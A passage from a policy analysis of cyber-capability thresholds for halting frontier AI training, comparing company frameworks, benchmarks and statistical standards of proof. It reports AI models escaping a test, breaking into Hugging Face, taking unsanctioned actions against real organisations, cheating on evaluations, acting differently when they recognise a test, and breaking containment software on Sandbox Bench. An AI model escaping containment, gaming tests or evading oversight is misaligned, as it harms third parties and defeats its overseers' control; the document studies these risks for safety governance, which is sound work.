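Meta's examples of a High result on the harder tests are one complete attack on a corporate-scale network in ten tries, without setting off an alarm, or one working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. A High result restricts release. Meta's Critical level applies when continued development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or when a release would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. Development then continues only if Meta judges the risk acceptable. But Meta tests the base model when assessing ongoing development, and says it adds extra tools when assessing customer-facing releases. The decision to keep training could therefore rest on the less demanding test, without those tools.

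Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no comparable threshold, at least in the version that took effect in July. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Separate compliance documents cover legal definitions such as California's, and would have to deal with cyberattacks because the state's definition includes them. The policy's omission of cyberattacks is still odd, because according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), hacking accounted for more of the changes in the risk report than anything else, though it had no chapter or rating of its own. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, states in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member has published a framework identifying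 advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

### Autonomous, hardened, many, critical, severe

Disputes about whether a model has crossed one of these lines will often depend on a single adjective, such as "autonomous". OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", but when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this level, it used the phrase "without a person guiding each step". An operator who checks once a day and restarts a stuck run has intervened but has guided very little. California's wording excludes attacks under meaningful human supervision, so an attack might fall outside the law's definition merely because an operator was watching. Testers could avoid many of these disputes by recording how many minutes of human work each success took and how skilled the work was.

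In its table of thresholds, OpenAI specifies "reasonably hardened" targets for High and "hardened" ones for Critical but doesn't explain the difference. Meta asks whether the target's security is "typical for that class of environment", which may mean poor security at a rural water company. An attack on that company could meet Meta's test but not OpenAI's, although it might hurt more people than a break-in at a well-defended bank.

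"Many" could refer to products or to machines. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra came from a hardened browser, a hardened operating system and two zero-days that the model used while attempting a benchmark based on Chrome's JavaScript engine. These are few products, but software of this kind runs on an enormous number of devices. Counting by machine seems to fit the threshold's purpose better, since the harm depends on how many people are exposed.

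The word "critical" has at least four meanings. OpenAI uses it for its top level. Google calls all its ordinary thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and the cyber one is probably closer to OpenAI's High. In the CVSS scoring system, a critical flaw scores 9 or above. "Critical systems" usually means power stations and hospitals, but the ones OpenAI relied on were a browser and an operating system. Readers learn very little from a headline saying that a model has "reached a critical cyber level" unless it names the company.

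OpenAI's documents define "severe" differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework follows California law and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Both use the same description of a model's abilities, but their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Google's glossary gives no figure. The phrase "all severity levels" poses a separate problem because it refers to the flaws, not the damage. Taken literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws. OpenAI presumably means flaws up to and including the worst.

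The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that name the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. This would settle some of these arguments in advance, but only for the scenarios that companies anticipated.

### A worked example

Imagine a model called Larch. Beginners attacking a small firm's network succeed 5 per cent of the time without it and 30 per cent with it. Larch has also found three serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but an expert chose which code to examine and repaired its half-finished exploits. It completed two of ten attacks without human help on a simulated corporate network with standard professional defences, one without setting off an alarm.

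| Wording | Does Larch trip it? | Deciding fact | What happens to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Yes, if the losses would be "serious" | Two attacks carried out alone | Such a system should never have existed |
| Enforceable version of the Beijing sentence | No | It requires three successes in ten | Continues |
| Athens list | Perhaps | The discovery wasn't autonomous, but the uplift may facilitate large-scale attacks | Continues; the proposals mainly limit deployment |
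| OpenAI, High | Probably | Two attacks on a reasonably hardened network | Continues under security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Probably not | Expert help, only three flaws, no sign of a novel strategy | Continues |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Depends on the damage | A small firm may not be a "high impact" target | Continues |
| Meta, High | Yes | One undetected success in ten tries | Continues; release needs safeguards |
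| Anthropic, scaling policy | No | No cyber threshold | Continues |

Two successful attacks in ten attempts meet Meta's threshold. They would fall short of the three that the enforceable clause requires, even if the regulator had put this network on its list. If Larch's true success rate is 20 per cent, it has a 32 per cent chance of succeeding at least three times in another ten attempts. A model with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent would miss the threshold by chance 38 per cent of the time. To work, the clause would need to require more than ten attempts or include a rule for borderline results.

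The novice trial alone is not enough to settle any row of the table, although it implies a large increase in break-ins, from 50 per thousand attempts to about 300. For Google's threshold, someone would also have to show that beginners could do severe harm with the extra success, and check that the unaided group used no AI. If that group used ordinary chatbots, 5 per cent is too high a baseline.

The OpenAI Critical row is the least certain. Larch hasn't met the definition, but OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Two solo successes with modest effort might create that doubt, especially if nobody had yet tried better tools or more computing power.

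### Too early or too late

Low thresholds are a problem because models soon pass them. Larch's hacking ability would be unremarkable by late 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra was solving the AI Security Institute's hardest range in every completed run. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and the discovery wording from Athens was out of date within months. A trigger set now at either of the lower levels would be met on the day it took effect, so it would amount to an immediate halt. Some campaigners want that, but they would still have to defend it as an immediate halt, and governments willing to sign a conditional promise might well refuse.

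A high threshold, by contrast, may not be reached until after a real intrusion. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, so by the company's own ratings the models that broke into Hugging Face were below that level. A threshold also can't help much if developers don't expect a model to be near it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

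Models can also move from one level to the next quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on one hacking exercise rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. Quarterly tests would have allowed perhaps two warnings in that time.

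Many people reply that there should be several thresholds, each with its own response. A developer might restrict release at the novice uplift level, give software makers a head start at the discovery level, and stop training at the end-to-end level. Google's alert thresholds and Meta's provisional High rating, which applies until the harder tests are finished, are modest versions of this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when developers build AIs above a given capability level, which is more like a timetable than a single stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of limits. The company left the exact level open. One measure it suggested is perplexity, which shows how well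 a model predicts text but may be a poor guide to whether it can carry out a cyberattack.

Graduated thresholds work only if the early ones give enough warning, and nobody has a good way to work out how far apart to set them. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026), in its account of the policy's first year, admits that its techniques couldn't confidently predict that margin and it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Google may also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the main threshold is still distant. That is reasonable when the first alert was badly placed, but it gives a company under commercial pressure an easy way to keep going.

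Another reply is to assume that a model has crossed the threshold when the developer can't rule it out. OpenAI describes doing this in its governance framework, where it also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high threshold then takes effect earlier without being redefined. But dangerous capabilities get harder to rule out as models improve. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold on automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If developers can never rule out a dangerous capability, the halt becomes permanent unless the condition for resuming depends on safeguards instead.

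Meta argues that a threshold based on damage should last longer than one based on capabilities, because the catastrophes worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities. Such a threshold would also not be triggered by a model that routinely finds flaws for software makers but poses little risk of catastrophe. However, Meta has to turn the outcomes into capability tests before anyone can apply the threshold, and those tests become outdated, as other capability tests do.

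Competition can loosen any of these thresholds. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected, since its own model would then add little risk. Each company can reason this way about the others. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. If all the leading developers shared a threshold, at any level, they could no longer use competition as an excuse to loosen it.

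For a halt to training, as opposed to limits on release, the end-to-end level with a presumption against the developer looks like the most defensible choice. It addresses the danger inside the laboratory, and the presumption offsets some of the delay. At least one model has already passed OpenAI's highest level, Critical, so a drafter starting in December 2026 could either accept an immediate halt or define a higher level, such as a model that keeps its access to a live network while skilled defenders try to remove it. Testing for that safely would be much harder than running a simulated attack.

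## How the capability is tested and how far the tests can be trusted

Testers measure hacking ability in several ways, from puzzles with a known answer to attacks on widely used software. A puzzle may take minutes, and a program can score it. A search for new flaws in a browser can run for days, and an expert then has to check that the flaws are real. The slow tests are much better evidence about real attacks, but a developer can't easily repeat them every week during training.

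### Puzzles and known flaws

Capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden string, are the least realistic tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent. AISI reported that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

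OpenAI retired its own puzzles before it assessed GPT-6 Astra because they had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too near the maximum for the scores to show which was better. Harder puzzles would fix that, but each would still test one skill and have a guaranteed solution, whereas a real attacker can spend weeks on a program that has no usable flaw.

Reproduction tests use known flaws in real software. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* lists 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for authorised security work, 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. These scores are less than four points apart, so this test is close to saturation too. It also leaves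 out the two hardest parts of an attacker's job, finding the flaw and turning it into a working attack, because the description tells the model where to look and triggering the flaw is enough to pass.

SEC-Bench Pro is closer to real vulnerability discovery. It covers 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public grading program couldn't accurately trace a crash to its cause, so OpenAI had a second AI agent audit each solution. Astra's score of 85.4 per cent therefore depends partly on that agent's judgment.

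### Writing exploits

ExploitBench tests whether a model can go beyond reproducing a known flaw and use it to take control of the program. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, the model gets the code, a short description and the patch. It earns credit for up to 16 verified steps, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of its choice, and gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts reaches the last step.

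The system card confirms the 100 per cent score that OpenAI announced for Astra, which the model achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to get in. Allowing five attempts at each flaw also raises the score. A model that succeeded on only half its attempts at each of the 41 flaws would still have a 27 per cent chance of a perfect score, since (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 0.27.

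OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it. Part of the drop is probably because Astra remembered older flaws from its training data, but OpenAI warns in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

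ExploitGym is broader, with 869 challenges: 502 from ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 from V8 and 186 from the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must build an exploit that retrieves a string from a remote machine. It gets no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. The system card plots Astra's success rate against the amount of text the model produced, and the launch announcement gives it as 42.4 per cent, or roughly 370 challenges. OpenAI had lifted the usual six-hour limit, which it says made little difference.

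| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering), one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% |

These are OpenAI's own figures from September, and they describe its previous flagship. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a separate *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

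The last row may matter most for a training halt. Sandbox Bench contains 22 pieces of software modelled on those OpenAI uses to contain its models and handle their files, and nearly all the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the 22 pieces and Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components because further layers surround them. Even so, a trigger aimed at danger inside the laboratory should measure something close to a model's ability to get through the first layer of its own containment.

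### Whole networks

None of these tests involves moving through a network. Cyber ranges test this, though AISI's first two, The Last Ones and the industrial range Cooling Tower, started with the attacker already inside. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A difference this small is not meaningful, because three successes in ten are compatible with any true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. Even Mythos Preview's 6 in 10 is weak evidence that it was the better attacker.

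The results from Zero Energy are too lopsided for that worry to apply. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design went through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on this range. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in its first 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

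*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer". The jump from no successes to success on every attempt between one OpenAI model and the next is a problem for anyone designing a trigger, because thresholds of 3 in 10 and 9 in 10 would both have tripped on the same model, without any earlier warning.

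The setup mistake gave the attacker a head start and there were no defenders, so the runs are limited evidence of how an attack on a real company would go. The AI Security Institute noted that its earlier ranges also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that set off forty alerts would score the same as one that set off none.

Irregular separately tests the skill that the ranges leave out, evading detection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on its simulated network attacks rose from 94 to 100 per cent, while success at evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. Ranges therefore probably exaggerate how much more dangerous Astra is to a bank with security staff on duty at night, though they may be about right for a school where nobody reads the alerts. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that AISI consulted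 while building its harder ranges, has nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can handle. It estimates how long each of its short tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

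In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, a roughly threefold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR, a research organisation, tests the broader skill of completing software tasks, and its data imply a doubling about every 4.2 months.

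AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The figures support a doubling time of months, but a regulator can't use them to predict when a model will reach a given threshold. If the doubling time were 4.7 months, a threshold set at twice the task length that today's best model can manage would give less than five months' notice.

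### Experts, real software and real beginners

Searching for unknown flaws in software that people actually use comes closest of all the tests to OpenAI's wording for Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating system's core, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It had a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

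This is strong evidence that the model can do such things, but weaker evidence of how often it can. OpenAI chose the targets. It is withholding their names while the flaws may remain unfixed, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has more targets, with 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings don't consistently predict how often a model succeeds. Some successes were also only part of an attack. In one case, Irregular had switched off a browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so the exploit would have needed a second flaw to work on most people's machines.

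Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, while OpenAI concluded that Astra had broken a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both may be right, because neither has published a definition of "hardened" and OpenAI may have let the model work for longer. But OpenAI judged its own model more strictly than the outside tester did, and a regulator who had only Irregular's report could reasonably have decided that Astra fell short of Critical.

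None of these tests includes a human user. Only a randomised trial comparing beginners who use the model with beginners who don't can measure how much it helps them, known as novice uplift. OpenAI's cyber assessment of Astra did not include such a trial.

One obstacle is the number of participants needed. If the model raised the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent, as with the imaginary Larch, about 35 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If it raised the rate from 5 to 10 per cent, which would still double the number of break-ins, each group would need about 435 people. The developer might release another model before anyone could recruit that many.

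A model like GPT-6.2 Astra needs so little human help that, with its safeguards off, a trial with beginners might mostly measure whether they can ask it to do the task. The trial would be more informative with the safeguards on, because it would show whether unskilled people can get round them, though that matters mainly for deciding whether to release the model.

### Repeated attempts

All these scores depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, attempts and computing power. Sol scored only 5.5 per cent on the newer ExploitBench flaws, largely because the number of steps was limited. It scored 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. On ExploitGym, Machine Heart reported 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. That specialised version of an older model came within three points of Astra's score, although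 the comparison is loose because OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version of ExploitGym.

The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

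| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

A threshold that doesn't fix the number of attempts is close to meaningless, because the same model could look harmless or alarming depending on whether its developer reported one attempt or a hundred. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, a model with a 2 per cent success rate would cost an attacker $8,400 per success on average. A drafter could set the threshold as a cost per success, which would also account for the choice between many cheap attempts and a few expensive ones.

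The formula can also overstate how much repeated attempts help, because attempts are seldom independent. On SRE-Bench, Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it should have solved 96 per cent in four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴), but it solved 68.7 per cent. Some tasks were easy for Sol, and others were so hard that no number of attempts would have helped much. Testers should therefore report the success rate for each task. Astra averaged 59 per cent on Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios, but a model could get that average by solving every scenario about 59 per cent of the time or by always solving some and never solving the rest. Astra solved 9 of the 10 at least once.

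How well the formula fits also depends on what the attacker is attempting. It describes searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program fairly well, because the attacker can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. It fits attacks on a live network less well, because failures there may alert the defenders.

### What would count as proof

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer. Testers have to check for cheating because models do attempt it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models in one AISI study tried forbidden shortcuts.

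A failure proves much less than a success. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too soon. To rule out a success rate of 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, they would need 149 failures in a row. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, but by the same standard its true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 35 per cent. Any result is harder to interpret if the model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

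A trigger needs a standard of proof because of this asymmetry. The standard could be a demonstration that the model has the capability, a judgment that it probably does, or only an inability to rule it out. OpenAI used the third standard for Astra in August, based on preliminary evaluations.

A standard that requires the capability to be demonstrated is the hardest to dispute, but it gives a developer a reason to test less. A "cannot rule out" standard reverses that incentive, because the developer has to show the model convincingly failing hard tests if it wants to continue training. This works only while there are tests hard enough for the model to fail. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not that it is below any higher one. If a model has solved every test its testers have the resources to build, the "cannot rule out" finding is automatic and the developer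 learns nothing from it.

The right standard depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a needless halt does harm F and carrying on with a dangerous model does harm M. Halting is better when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds F / (F + M). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two harms are equal and 5 per cent if M is 19 times F. Nobody knows the true ratio of M to F, but people who favour the "cannot rule out" standard are in effect claiming that it is very large.

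False alarms would be disruptive. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it delayed parts of its development for several weeks and expected its safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defensive security. A false alarm would cause the same disruption for no benefit. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. The enforceable version of the Beijing sentence requires a test every four weeks, or 13 a year. If each test had a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one a year. A company or government that had halted training twice because of false alarms would probably weaken the trigger before a third.

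If a test misses a dangerous capability, the model continues training under precautions meant for a weaker one. This is roughly what happened before OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026. The mistake may also be impossible to undo if the model attacks someone or a thief copies it in the meantime.

A false alarm does more harm the longer the halt lasts, so the standard of proof could rise with the length of the halt. A two-week pause to test the model properly might require only that the capability can't be ruled out, while a six-month halt might require a demonstration of the capability that an outside body has confirmed.

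### Who should run the tests

Developers can test earliest and most often. They have every version of the model, can switch off its refusals, and know which tools help it perform best. An outside tester may get one version shortly before release, and that version can be out of date. When AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, the new version completed a cyber range that the earlier one had not.

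Developers have a commercial reason to report high exploit scores, but only up to the threshold that would require them to halt training. Defenders will pay for a model that finds security flaws, so OpenAI's launch announcement lists Astra's exploit scores alongside its scores for coding and office work.

Outside testers have less of a stake in the results than developers do, though a firm like Irregular needs developers' cooperation to do its work. Their tests can also cause harm, so they need containment as good as the developer's. In an AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other intrusions by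 Claude models, which happened in tests that a single outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the developer to run tests throughout training that need few resources, and for an outside body to write the tests used to decide whether to halt training. The outside body would keep its tests secret so that no model could learn the answers, and would read the records of each run. It would also need the right to demand a more recent copy of the model and more attempts.

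## Existing hacking tools as the baseline

A test score shows what a model can do, but an attacker may be able to do the same thing without it. Marginal risk is the additional harm possible with the model compared with a baseline, such as the tools attackers already have. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

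The expected harm from attacks in a year is roughly N × p × L, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds and L is the average loss. The marginal risk is this product with the model minus the product without it. Most hacking tests measure only p. If a model doubles the success rate and lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, expected harm rises twentyfold at the same average loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more detailed version of this method. It estimates the risk in scenarios ranging from phishing to espionage, first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using AI fully.

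### What attackers already have

Vulnerability scanners check machines on a network against a list of known flaws. Companies and attackers both use them. Fuzzers can find flaws that nobody has listed, by feeding a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. A person usually then has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash.

Metasploit, a free exploit framework released in 2003, collects working exploits for known flaws and gives them a common set of controls. Professional testers use it to show clients what an intruder could do. It also lets someone with modest skills use an expert's exploit if the target hasn't installed the patch. The user still has to choose the target and decide what to do after getting in.

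Criminals sell more complete products. An exploit kit tries a series of known flaws on the browser of everyone who visits a booby-trapped website, and its developers rent it out. Ransomware services supply a way to collect payment and the software that encrypts a victim's files, while "affiliates" break in and share the ransom. Mercenary spyware, such as NSO Group's Pegasus, gives government customers control of a target's phone, sometimes without the owner tapping on anything. Of these products, spyware comes closest to giving expert-level attacks to buyers with no expertise, but its price and the vendor's choice of customers keep it scarce.

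### Machine hacking from 2016 to 2025

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first hacking tournament for machines in Las Vegas in August 2016. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems had to find flaws in programs written for the contest, patch their own copies and attack their rivals' copies, with no human help. The organisers passed each system's patches to its opponents, which could look for ways around them. Some of the programs recreated famous flaws. Six of the seven systems patched the flaw exploited by SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

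The winner, Mayhem, then entered the human tournament at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last of 15 teams, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days. Brumley (2018), whose company built Mayhem, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the machine was precise and tireless but looked only for the kinds of flaw it had been programmed to find. In an earlier study, Mayhem examined 37,391 Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs, at a cost of 28 cents per bug. About 250 of the bugs led to exploits that gave control of a command line, at $21 per exploit.

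DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, added language models and used real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted most of the flaws. Contestants had to find and repair flaws rather than attack one another. A system could prove a flaw existed just by producing an input that made the program misbehave, which is well short of an exploit.

| | 2016 final | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
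|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Written for the contest | Real, with planted flaws | Real, with planted flaws |
| Planted flaws found | No total in DARPA's results | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | No total in DARPA's results | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Other real flaws found | Not applicable | 1 | 18 |
| Cost per successful task | Not given | Not given | About $152 |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024). The percentages and the figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analysed the contest's records in *SoK* and counted 25 real flaws instead of 18.

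The $152 is the cost per task, not per flaw found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be demonstrating a flaw, patching it, judging a bug report or linking several of these together. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. That spending also paid for patches, and the teams duplicated much of one another's work.

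The final was also easier than the 86 per cent suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without any language model, on the same software and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Several teams lost more points to crashes and full disks than to a lack of hacking skill. Repairs were less reliable than discoveries. The researchers gave the flaws to a general-purpose coding agent, and experts found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

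### Does toleration of older tools settle the matter?

A sceptic about a cyber trigger can use this history to argue that a frontier model is one more automated tool, so there is no reason to single out its training for a halt. For more than 20 years, people have freely published scanners, fuzzers and working exploits, because defenders need them and attackers would have written their own anyway. The US government also paid for machines that hack. DARPA (2016) released all the code its finalists' machines produced during the final, and the 2025 finalists had to make their whole systems open source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the general principle that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities.

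The principle is sound, but the history supports it less well than it seems to. Governments have not tolerated everything on the list. Police arrest people who run ransomware services, and diplomats have spent years trying to restrain the spyware trade. The tools governments left alone mostly required a skilled person to do the rest of the work. The argument also treats a model as a substitute for these tools, but a model can also run them. In the 2025 final, five of the seven teams had language models write promising inputs and pass them to fuzzers, which then tried variations. An agent that can operate a scanner, a fuzzer and Metasploit makes all three more dangerous, so their existence is partly a reason to worry about the agent.

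The clearest difference between language models and older tools is that the models can understand unfamiliar code. Plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where an input often has to follow a complicated format to reach the flaw. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the language models, which could read the source code, work out what a valid file looked like and write one that triggered the flaw. The models were especially good at examining recent changes to a program, which accounted for 15 of the 22 flaws.

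DARPA's 2025 contest provides no evidence about chaining, because it did not require systems to use one success to reach the next. With the older tools, a person reads the scanner's report, picks an exploit and decides where to go from the first machine. GPT-6.2 Astra did all of this by itself on the Zero Energy range. This is a real change, because none of the listed conventional tools can do that on a network it has never seen.

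The evidence on adaptation is more mixed. A packaged exploit fails if the target runs a slightly different version, whereas a model can read the error and rewrite its code. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was almost no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, so models may adapt much better to software than to people who are trying to stop them. The machines in the 2016 contest could also adapt to a rival's patch, within the contest's narrow rules.

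Low-cost exploits are not new. Mayhem's cost $21 each, far less than GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run on Zero Energy, but they worked on whatever was easiest to break among thousands of Linux programs. Difficult targets used to be expensive to break. Brumley describes a hacker who won $145,000 at a 2016 competition for breaking three leading browsers, about $48,000 each. Comparing costs is informative only if the target is the same. The Last Ones, an easier range than Zero Energy, takes a human about 20 hours, and few experts would work that long for $168.

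Attacking many targets at once isn't new either. The SQL Slammer worm infected most vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes, but every copy used the same flaw, so a single patch stopped them all. A ransomware gang can vary its methods from victim to victim, but only as fast as its skilled members can work. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for about 5,950 intrusion attempts, each adjusted to its target. In the formula, these attempts raise N without the drop in p that usually comes with mass attacks. A test of one model on one network can't detect this effect.

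The sceptic's argument is weakest when the danger is a model that attacks someone from inside the laboratory without being asked. This danger is also the best justification for stopping training. Metasploit does nothing until somebody runs it, so the baseline for this risk is close to zero. The risk also adds up across developers. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance. A second developer therefore can't excuse its own model on the grounds that a similarly risky one already exists.

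### How a moving baseline defeats the trigger

Suppose a trigger applies when a model raises beginners' success rate by at least 10 percentage points over "existing tools". Beginners succeed 5 per cent of the time without AI. Five models then come out one after another, each adding 5 points.

| Model | Beginners' success rate | Uplift over no AI | Uplift over the best model already available |
|---|---|---|---|
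| First | 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 15% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Third | 20% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Fourth | 25% | 20 points | 5 points |
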